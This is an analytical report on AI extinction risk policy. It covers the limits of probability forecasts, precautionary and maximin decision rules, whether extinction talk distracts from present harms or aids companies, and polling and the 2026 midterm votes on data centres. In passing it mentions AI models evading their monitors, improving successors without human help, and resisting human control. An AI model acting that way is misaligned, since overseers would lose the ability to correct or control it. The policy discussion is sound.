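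Instead, people multiply guesses. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter in which the essay appeared, gave a 95% chance that someone builds human-level AI, 65% that powerful agents arrive before controlling them becomes easy, 20% that their goals go wrong, 50% that such agents could take over, and 15% that no well-behaved AI stops them. The product is about 1%. Raising the third figure to 60% and the last to 50%, values many researchers would consider reasonable, increases the result to 9% (own calculation). The steps may also depend on one another. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. His mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next.

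Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only appeal to a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to show why this doesn't work for rare events. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but an examiner would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing F come out ahead under the logarithmic score, which heavily punishes giving a low probability to something that then happens. Under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the examiner would need about a trillion. F and G disagree on only one event in a hundred, and the difference in their scores is tiny compared with the variation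 due to luck.

Those huge numbers rest on the assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would affect them equally and cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event whose true chance was below 1% (own calculation). Such a tournament would be very large but possible, so the two men go too far in calling this kind of error undetectable. Their conclusion about extinction mostly holds, because a good record on a thousand ordinary rare events would not show that someone can predict the behaviour of machines that don't yet exist.

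They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to avoid estimates close to zero, since the penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then occurs is infinite.

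Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state owes its citizens an explanation when it limits their freedom, and should not limit it based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and researchers would lose models they benefit from, and an official could not explain to them why the risk is 10% and not 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

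This premise counts most against bans and licences, and little against public research, which restricts nobody's freedom. A good explanation also doesn't always need a number. Health officials quarantine travellers early in an epidemic, before they know how deadly the disease is, and most people accept the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves prefer plain warnings to invented precision. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, but praise it for being blunt and leaving out percentages.

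### Do the objections go too far?

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers are still guessing, only less clearly. One reader may take a "negligible" risk to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion. Comparing people's estimates before and after an event also reveals what they had assumed. Suppose an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. Someone who put the risk of extinction at one in a million might raise it to one in a thousand, while someone who was at 10% and had expected such attacks might move only to 10.2%.

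Forecasts of single events can also be useful. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators disagreed about whether it would. The combined forecast on the website Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and about 70% two weeks before the invasion. This is good evidence that people can usefully forecast wars, where there are precedents and the answer comes within months, but it is little evidence that they can do the same for extinction by 2100.

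Several readers of AI Snake Oil made a stronger objection, that uncertainty does not favour inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by saying that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation with no reference class. One reader borrowed the example of reliable but vague news that aliens will reach Earth in 20 years. Nobody could calculate the danger, but preparing would obviously be sensible. In this example, the aliens' arrival is a given, which sceptics would dispute for superintelligence, but it does show that the lack of a reference class is no reason to relax.

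A forecast of catastrophe already includes a guess about what governments will do. If forecasters give a low number because they expect strong regulation, a minister who cites that number as a reason not to regulate has misread it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative avoided this problem by stating its assumption about safeguards. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if no further safeguards appear.

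### Rules for deciding without a probability

Officials can sometimes avoid the dispute over probability by asking how large the risk would have to be for a measure to make sense. A modest research programme is worth funding if it lowers the risk very slightly, so almost everyone's estimate is high enough to justify it. But a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile, on the rough reckoning in the previous section. That is more than the median superforecaster's entire estimate of the risk in 2022 but only a twentieth of the latest median among AI researchers, so the case for a pause depends on who is right.

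Other rules try to do without probabilities, and the best known is the precautionary principle. Under its mild form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This answers officials who want proof before they act, but it doesn't specify how much they should do. A stronger form forbids an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence comes close to this stronger form.

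Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution. A ban on advanced AI might delay cures for diseases, and nobody can prove that the ban would be safe either. People who apply the principle usually avoid this problem by considering the risks of the technology and ignoring those of the ban.

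Under maximin, a more exact rule, a decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If building superintelligence could end in extinction and not building it could at worst mean poverty and illness that AI would have relieved, maximin favours not building it. The rule's great weakness is that it gives the same result whether the chance of extinction is one in ten or one in a trillion. Governments that followed it consistently would spend heavily to prevent any disaster that someone can imagine.

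In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule terrible for regulation in general but attractive under certain conditions. One is that the worst outcome is so bad, or likely enough, that an ordinary cost-benefit test would recommend preventing it anyway. Another is that extreme outcomes are unusually likely compared with moderately bad ones, and a third is that nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even then, he is wary if prevention would be very costly or would give up a chance of enormous benefits. AI plausibly meets the third condition, but a lasting ban would give up that chance, while compulsory safety tests would mostly preserve it.

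Maximin also gives no clear answer when the precaution could itself end in catastrophe. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, proposed an international limit on computing power for AI. According to International Business Times, he wanted data centres in countries that broke it "destroyed by air strike". If such a country had nuclear weapons, enforcing the limit might start a nuclear war. A ban that only careful countries obeyed could also let careless ones build the first superintelligence. Acting and not acting then both have a terrible worst case, and a government can use maximin to choose between them only if it can judge which is worse.

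At that point governments again need some judgement of likelihood, even if they can't measure it. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could in principle push one towards it, so asteroid defence carries its own catastrophic risk. But titotal thinks it reasonable to be confident that this won't happen, because very few people want to kill billions, the project would need dozens or hundreds of them to cooperate, and hitting a planet is harder than missing it. No one can measure that probability either, but reasons like these are enough to rank the two dangers. Governments could use the same kind of argument to compare the risks of a ban with those of continuing, though the conclusion would be much less certain.

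A third approach is to choose policies that work tolerably well whichever view of AI is right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended this in 2024 and developed the idea in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and advise governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks whose form nobody can predict. Their suggestions include early-warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because a failure there could affect everyone.

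In November 2025 they published a list of shared views with Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two groups disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is, but both supported transparency, audits and reporting, and wanted governments to get better at tracking what the companies do. If people who disagree this much can agree on these measures, a government doesn't need to settle the probability before adopting them.

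This approach has limits. It tends to select cheap measures, which may fall far short if the risk is 10% or more. Some policies also help in one future and do harm in another. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that releasing open models would strengthen society's defences if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government has to decide whether to allow such releases, and its decision will reflect a view about the odds even if it never publishes one.

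### Is it better to wait?

Officials who can't measure a risk today might be able to measure it next year, but by then it may be too late to act. Amodei cites this problem as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained that changing a technology becomes slow and expensive once companies and customers depend on it. He doubted that anyone could foresee a technology's effects well enough, so he advised choosing options whose mistakes people can discover early and correct cheaply.

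In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Suppose a hypothetical rule costs $40 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing $100 billion in damage, because the danger is as likely to be imaginary as real. Adopting the rule now is worth $10 billion on average. If a year's research would settle whether the danger is real, the government could wait and pay for the rule only if it was needed. Waiting would then be worth $30 billion on average, as long as the rule still worked after the delay. Waiting remains the better choice unless the chance of being too late, if the danger is real, exceeds two-thirds.

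If the possible damage is $1 trillion, the same calculation shows that waiting a year is better only if the chance of being too late is below about 4%. Waiting is never better if officials would learn nothing during the year, and the case for it weakens quickly as the possible loss grows.

Extinction is the most extreme irreversible loss, which favours acting early. Releasing an open model is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But precaution can also cause irreversible losses. The economist Robert Pindyck made this point about environmental policy, where money spent on the wrong equipment cannot be recovered if the danger turns out to be small. Deaths that occur because a pause delays a cure are also irreversible. A law is easier to undo, particularly if legislators give it an expiry date.

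Fast AI progress strengthens both the case for waiting and the case for acting now. Officials learn more about what AI systems can do in a year of fast progress than in a year of slow progress, and a rule passed now may soon be obsolete. But fast progress also raises the chance that waiting will be fatal. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, about twelve times as high. Both optimists and pessimists argued that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first, which would make waiting less dangerous, but nobody can guarantee that the smaller disasters will come first.

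The hardest case is recursive self-improvement, because it could shorten the time for learning from years to months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines that possibility, and its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Paul Christiano already sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). If he is right, a government that waits for clear evidence could easily act too late.

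A government that is unsure how large the risk is can prepare to slow AI down without yet doing so. It could learn to monitor large training runs, agree with other countries on how to verify a pause, and pass the legal powers it would need. "Pacing the Frontier", which was signed by AI company employees, asks for something like this. These preparations would cost far less than a pause and would shorten the delay if a pause became necessary. Officials would also have to decide beforehand what evidence would lead them to use these powers, such as a model that evades its monitors or improves its successor without human help. Otherwise they would have to settle the argument about probabilities during an emergency.

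## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms or serve the AI companies?

Some critics of extinction framing, which presents AI policy chiefly as a matter of human survival, are less concerned with how likely extinction is than with the effects of talking about it. They argue that such talk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, job loss and misinformation, or that it helps AI companies raise money and avoid regulation. Critics often make both charges, but either could be true without the other. The best evidence suggests that extinction talk does not distract ordinary citizens from present harms, but there is little evidence about legislators or funders. The companies probably gain something from the framing, but this is weaker evidence of insincerity than critics suggest.

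### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

In June 2023, a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this passage and disputes it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna complained in *Scientific American* that company research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". *Noema*'s *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* named mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse among the problems that regulators, researchers and the public might neglect.

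The journalist Karl Bode made this charge against the press. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) argued that doomsday stories hide the deadlier problem that the regulators meant to protect the public no longer function. If he is right, people who fear extinction should worry too, because an agency that can't police ordinary products could hardly police frontier AI.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, accept that work on present and future dangers could in theory help each other. But they think the two compete under longtermism, because any violation of rights today looks trivial beside so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley reject longtermism as a basis for public budgets for a similar reason. The objection is strong against people who reason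 that way, but has little force against someone who fears extinction because it would kill everyone now alive.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, split the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't yet exist. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. The philosophers find little evidence that such talk causes any of the four effects. They add that the second premise could be false even if the first were true, because attention to one danger of AI can lead people to notice others. But they concede that some trade-offs are real.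 For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. One of the philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so independent evidence is especially useful.

### What happened when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

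Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the answers of people who had read about existential threats differed from the control group's. The figures in brackets are P values, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as clear evidence of an effect.

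| Judgement | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
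| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, and in the first study they made people slightly more worried about them. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

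One result does suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by almost half a point out of ten, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for clear evidence. The third study did not find the same drop, and its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points (own calculation). The studies might differ because of chance, the British participants, or the questions, since people rated one statement of each kind in the second study and all of them in the third. The article's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

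The design also limits what the experiments can show. Reading five headlines is different from living through months of alarming news. People can rate every danger highly, but a legislature that spends a week on one bill cannot spend that week on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results do not show how institutions set agendas, distribute funding and choose experts.

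### Newspapers, parliaments and funders

Extinction does not appear to be crowding other dangers out of the news, since it takes up a small share of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that described harm from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) mentioned harms to society such as job loss and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal problems such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them slightly more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

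These figures are approximate. A language model sorted the articles, and in a check against human judgements it put about 15% of the harms in an irrelevant category. The sample also left out most articles behind paywalls. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, found a similar emphasis on social and economic harms across six countries, but it used the same news database.

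Opinion pages in Sweden showed a similar pattern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, published up to October 2023. It classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks and 11 as mainly about long-term or existential ones. Pieces on short-term risks also increased more than those on long-term risks after the release of ChatGPT. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none of the 11. One of the researchers had co-written a piece whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so a colleague classified that one.

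Neither study covers the autumn of 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction in headlines around the world. A better test would compare the topics that the same newspapers or parliaments took up before and after a surge of extinction news. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a parliament.

Government action after the warnings of 2023 gives the objection only limited support. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning of extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023. Six months later, the Parliament passed the AI Act, which mostly regulates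 how people use AI. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Legislators may still have lost time to talk of extinction. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who think SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, steered American debate towards speculative threats. Talk of extinction may also affect which remedies officials consider. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that it favours central control of AI, but that some critics who focus on present harms also limit the options by treating reform as futile. The paper examines only one text from each camp, so its argument is plausible but doesn't show that governments are affected this way.

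The objection is more persuasive about money. Müller and Spielkamp write that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The funder has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It also ran a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). These sums can buy a lot of influence. Whether they took money away from work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded, which could have been something unrelated to AI.

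The trade-off also depends on the policy. An essay in TIME points out that independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that evade human control. A government that pays for good auditors gets some protection against both dangers. By contrast, a ban on superintelligence would not help someone the police arrest because of a facial recognition error.

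### What the companies gain

The "doom marketing" charge is that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies seeking enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Coxon had written that the fears inside the companies were "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and interprets the warnings as a claim that the insiders' own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

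Some investors plausibly hear the warnings this way, but there is little evidence that the warnings have raised much money. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have increased both investment and fear.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, suspects that AI companies talk about extinction as a political strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he compares them with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives avoid regulation by pointing to future dangers, which make present ones look small and suggest that only the makers of AI can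 control it. He notes that the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not stop their own work, and that European legislators were negotiating the AI Act at the time. Von der Leyen praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds after repeating their warning, and later pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in secret and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked.

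Kayser-Bril also observes that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. But it could equally suggest that frightening the public is usually bad for business, which would make it more likely that the AI executives mean what they say.

Müller and Spielkamp explain why extinction might be a convenient risk for a company to discuss. If AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about them. But a rule against discriminatory software could cost the company money next year. This argument holds only while governments do nothing about extinction, because a pause or a refused licence would cost the company money next year too.

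Regulation can help a large company if it hurts smaller ones more. Suppose a law requires a yearly safety audit that costs $20 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. The large company might therefore welcome the law. It might also steer the regulator afterwards by supplying it with experts and technical standards. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the regulation meant to restrain it in this way.

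### Can anyone tell capture from concern?

AI companies have both asked for regulation and lobbied against particular bills. Critics see this as proof of hypocrisy, but a company worried about extinction could also want regulation and oppose a bill it thought was badly written. Much of what the companies do fits either explanation.

| Conduct | If the company seeks an advantage | If the company is sincerely worried |
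|---|---|---|
| Warns of extinction | It is advertising its product | It believes the warning |
| Asks for compulsory tests | It wants to burden smaller rivals | It wants to restrain careless rivals |
| Keeps building powerful AI | It wants the profits | It thinks a careful company should lead |
| Opposes a particular bill | It wants to avoid the cost | It thinks the bill would not work |
| Backs rules that cost it more than its rivals | Unlikely | Likely, if the rules reduce the danger |
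| Stops staff from warning regulators | Likely, if the warnings could lead to costly rules | Unlikely |
| Fights rules on present harms | Likely | No reason to, unless the rules are bad |

The last three rows are the useful ones. SB 1047, for instance, was aimed at the largest models, so support for it would be hard to explain as an attempt to shut out small competitors. In July 2024 whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. If true, this counts against the company's sincerity, but it also fits badly with the marketing theory, because a company that profited from frightening stories would have less reason to suppress them.

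Anthropic is harder to judge. It has adopted a far shorter waiting period between models than the one Amodei recommends for the industry. A cynic would say it chose a period short enough to sacrifice little, while a defender would say it waits as long as it can without falling behind. Both are plausible, and the company's motives may well be mixed.

The self-interest theory can also become too flexible. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* suggests that companies preparing to sell shares benefit from hype about their models, and that a slower pace would suit them while they struggle to finance and build data centres. Both points are reasonable, but if speeding up and slowing down both count as evidence of self-interest, the companies' conduct can no longer test the theory.

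### Does the motive matter?

Many of the people raising the alarm have no obvious stake in the companies. The signatories of the 2023 statement included academics, politicians and philanthropists as well as executives. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year to criticise the industry freely. Some campaigners and researchers depend on grants for work on extinction, which could bias them too, but this would not mean they were promoting OpenAI.

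Companies can also benefit from dismissing the danger. Nvidia would lose sales in a slowdown, and Nick Clegg made a version of the distraction argument while he ran global affairs at Meta, saying that current problems with AI deserved full attention. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit these reassurances too.

Whether a warning is true does not depend on the motives of the people giving it. Cigarette companies had a financial motive to deny that smoking was dangerous, but it was medical research that proved them wrong. The arguments that AI systems might resist human control are public, so anyone can examine them without knowing who profits.

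Motives matter more when the public has only a company's word for something, such as what an unreleased model did in a private test. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that interviewers greet insiders' claims with awe and either ignore outside critics or treat them as token sceptics. Journalists could correct this by asking insiders for evidence, but they can't inspect an unreleased model. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The public would then depend less on the companies' honesty, provided the evaluators could publish their findings without permission.

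## How worried is the public, and does the worry affect votes?

Many Americans tell pollsters that AI could cause human extinction, but very few count AI among the issues that matter most to them. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, voters strongly opposed the data centres that AI runs on. Their main reasons seem to have been electricity bills, local effects and a general distrust of AI. There is little sign that fear of extinction decided many votes.

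### Believing it and voting on it

A poll can measure whether people agree with a statement, or salience, which is how important voters consider an issue compared with others. Politicians have more reason to respond to salience, because a voter who fears AI but votes based on grocery prices won't vote against them for disagreeing about AI.

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

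Only about 2% of voters both thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity and ranked it as a top issue. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (own calculation; both figures are approximate because of rounding). Believing extinction was likely therefore made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a priority. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction likely, so they must have had other reasons.

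The words "don't care" in the headline are too strong. People who are allowed to name only two issues have to leave out things they care about, and someone struggling to pay the rent may put that first. Others may think the danger is real but far off, or that no politician can do anything about it.

Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. His poll offers some support for this view. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already have the most contact with AI. The comparison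 is limited because voters could not respond to extinction after it happened. But a smaller AI disaster could have the effect Jain describes, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis.

Polls that ask milder questions find much more concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025, around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that had held steady. Worry about particular harms such as job loss and deepfakes had grown in some polls, but there was no strong evidence that worry about catastrophe was growing. The 60% and Jain's 27% can't be treated as a trend, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

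Proposals to limit AI also get large majorities in polls. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published just before the midterms, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A Common Dreams headline put support for the pause bill backed by Sanders at 68%. But survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a proposal, and most who agree have probably never had to weigh it against anything else. Some of the groups that commission polls about AI, including the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, also campaign for limits on it. Their results can be accurate, but a campaign is likely to choose questions that bring out agreement.

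### Why extinction came last in a message test

Another message might make AI a priority for voters if fear of extinction doesn't. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, studied which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes and as similar in length as possible, and tested them on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025.

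The test used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each message came up three or four times per person on average. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling. The method avoids a common problem with rating scales, which let people rate everything as important.

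| Theme | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | Especially strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Second | All three messages did about equally well |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Third | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Among the bottom three | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Among the bottom three | One unpopular message pulled the average down |
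| Existential risk | Last | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

Existential risk came last or second to last among the paper's themes in most demographic groups, and did a little better among the youngest adults. The paper's summary slightly overstates these results by describing existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

The ranking can help a campaign choose between messages, but it doesn't show how well any of them works. All six themes might move people to act, including the one that came last, or even the top theme might move hardly anyone. The test also relied on what people said they would do. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that came first may therefore be less effective in practice than it was in the test.

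Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can also change a theme's score a lot. The mental health theme would have scored about average without its message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Extinction might likewise have scored higher with a better message, although the researchers found that theme mattered more than style.

The researchers also have an interest in the result. They want to build public pressure for AI regulation, and in a five-country survey in June 2025 they had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. They describe the October test as validation of a strategy they already favoured. But they also take the danger of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of it moved them to act, so they would have had good reason to welcome the opposite result.

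### Three explanations from psychology

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people. One is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make us anxious, and we protect ourselves by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to our existing beliefs.

The risk of extinction also feels remote. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and many people know the idea mainly from films such as *The Terminator*, but any parent can imagine a teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement of May 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers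 reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

The last is a poor intuition for exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and more than 500-fold in three years, but most people guess far too low. So a scenario such as *AI 2027* can feel like fantasy even to a reader who accepts each step.

The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these causes from work in other fields and did not test them on AI. Their results fit remoteness much better than avoidance of death. If reminders of death were the main obstacle, messages about weapons of mass destruction and about children should have done worse. But the weapons messages came third, and the messages about children did well even though people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves. The data provide little evidence for or against exponential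 growth as a cause.

Other tests suggest that arguments about extinction can change minds, at least about the size of the risk. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had a small effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a larger one among 89 people surveyed before and after the Harvard event, held in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it.

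Trippenbach and colleagues had singled out the book's title as the kind of blunt message that most people would dismiss. The newcomers at Harvard took it seriously, but they had chosen to come and had listened to a talk and a discussion, and the survey had no comparison group. It could hardly have shown an effect on priorities, because 93% agreed before the event that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward. Jain's poll shows that someone can believe extinction is likely and still vote on other issues.

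### Did AI decide votes in the 2026 midterms?

On 3 November 2026, the day Democrats won control of Congress, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures about data centres. Counts range from 41, in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), to 47, in the pollster Alex Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). On either count, the side that wanted restrictions won every contest but one. The exception was in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review of large industrial projects.

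Lundry calculates that restrictions won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Support for restrictions averaged 81% where the ballot asked whether people wanted data centres, and 79% where it concerned a particular project. It averaged only 51% for general planning rules that did not mention data centres. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to undo the rezoning of land for a project that had reportedly already fallen through.

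These landslides are strong evidence that voters agree about data centres, but weak evidence that they prioritise the issue over others. A ballot measure asks only about data centres, so voters can reject one without giving up anything else they want. In a congressional election, they have to choose between candidates who also differ on the economy, immigration and other issues. The towns also weren't typical. More than half of the measures started with citizens rather than officials, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and 21 of them were in Ohio. Some residents clearly cared enough to collect signatures, but we can't infer from this how many people elsewhere would do the same.

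Polls show that opposition extends well beyond those towns. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. Poll results on whether this opposition affected their choice of candidate depend heavily on how the pollster asked.

| What the poll measured | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
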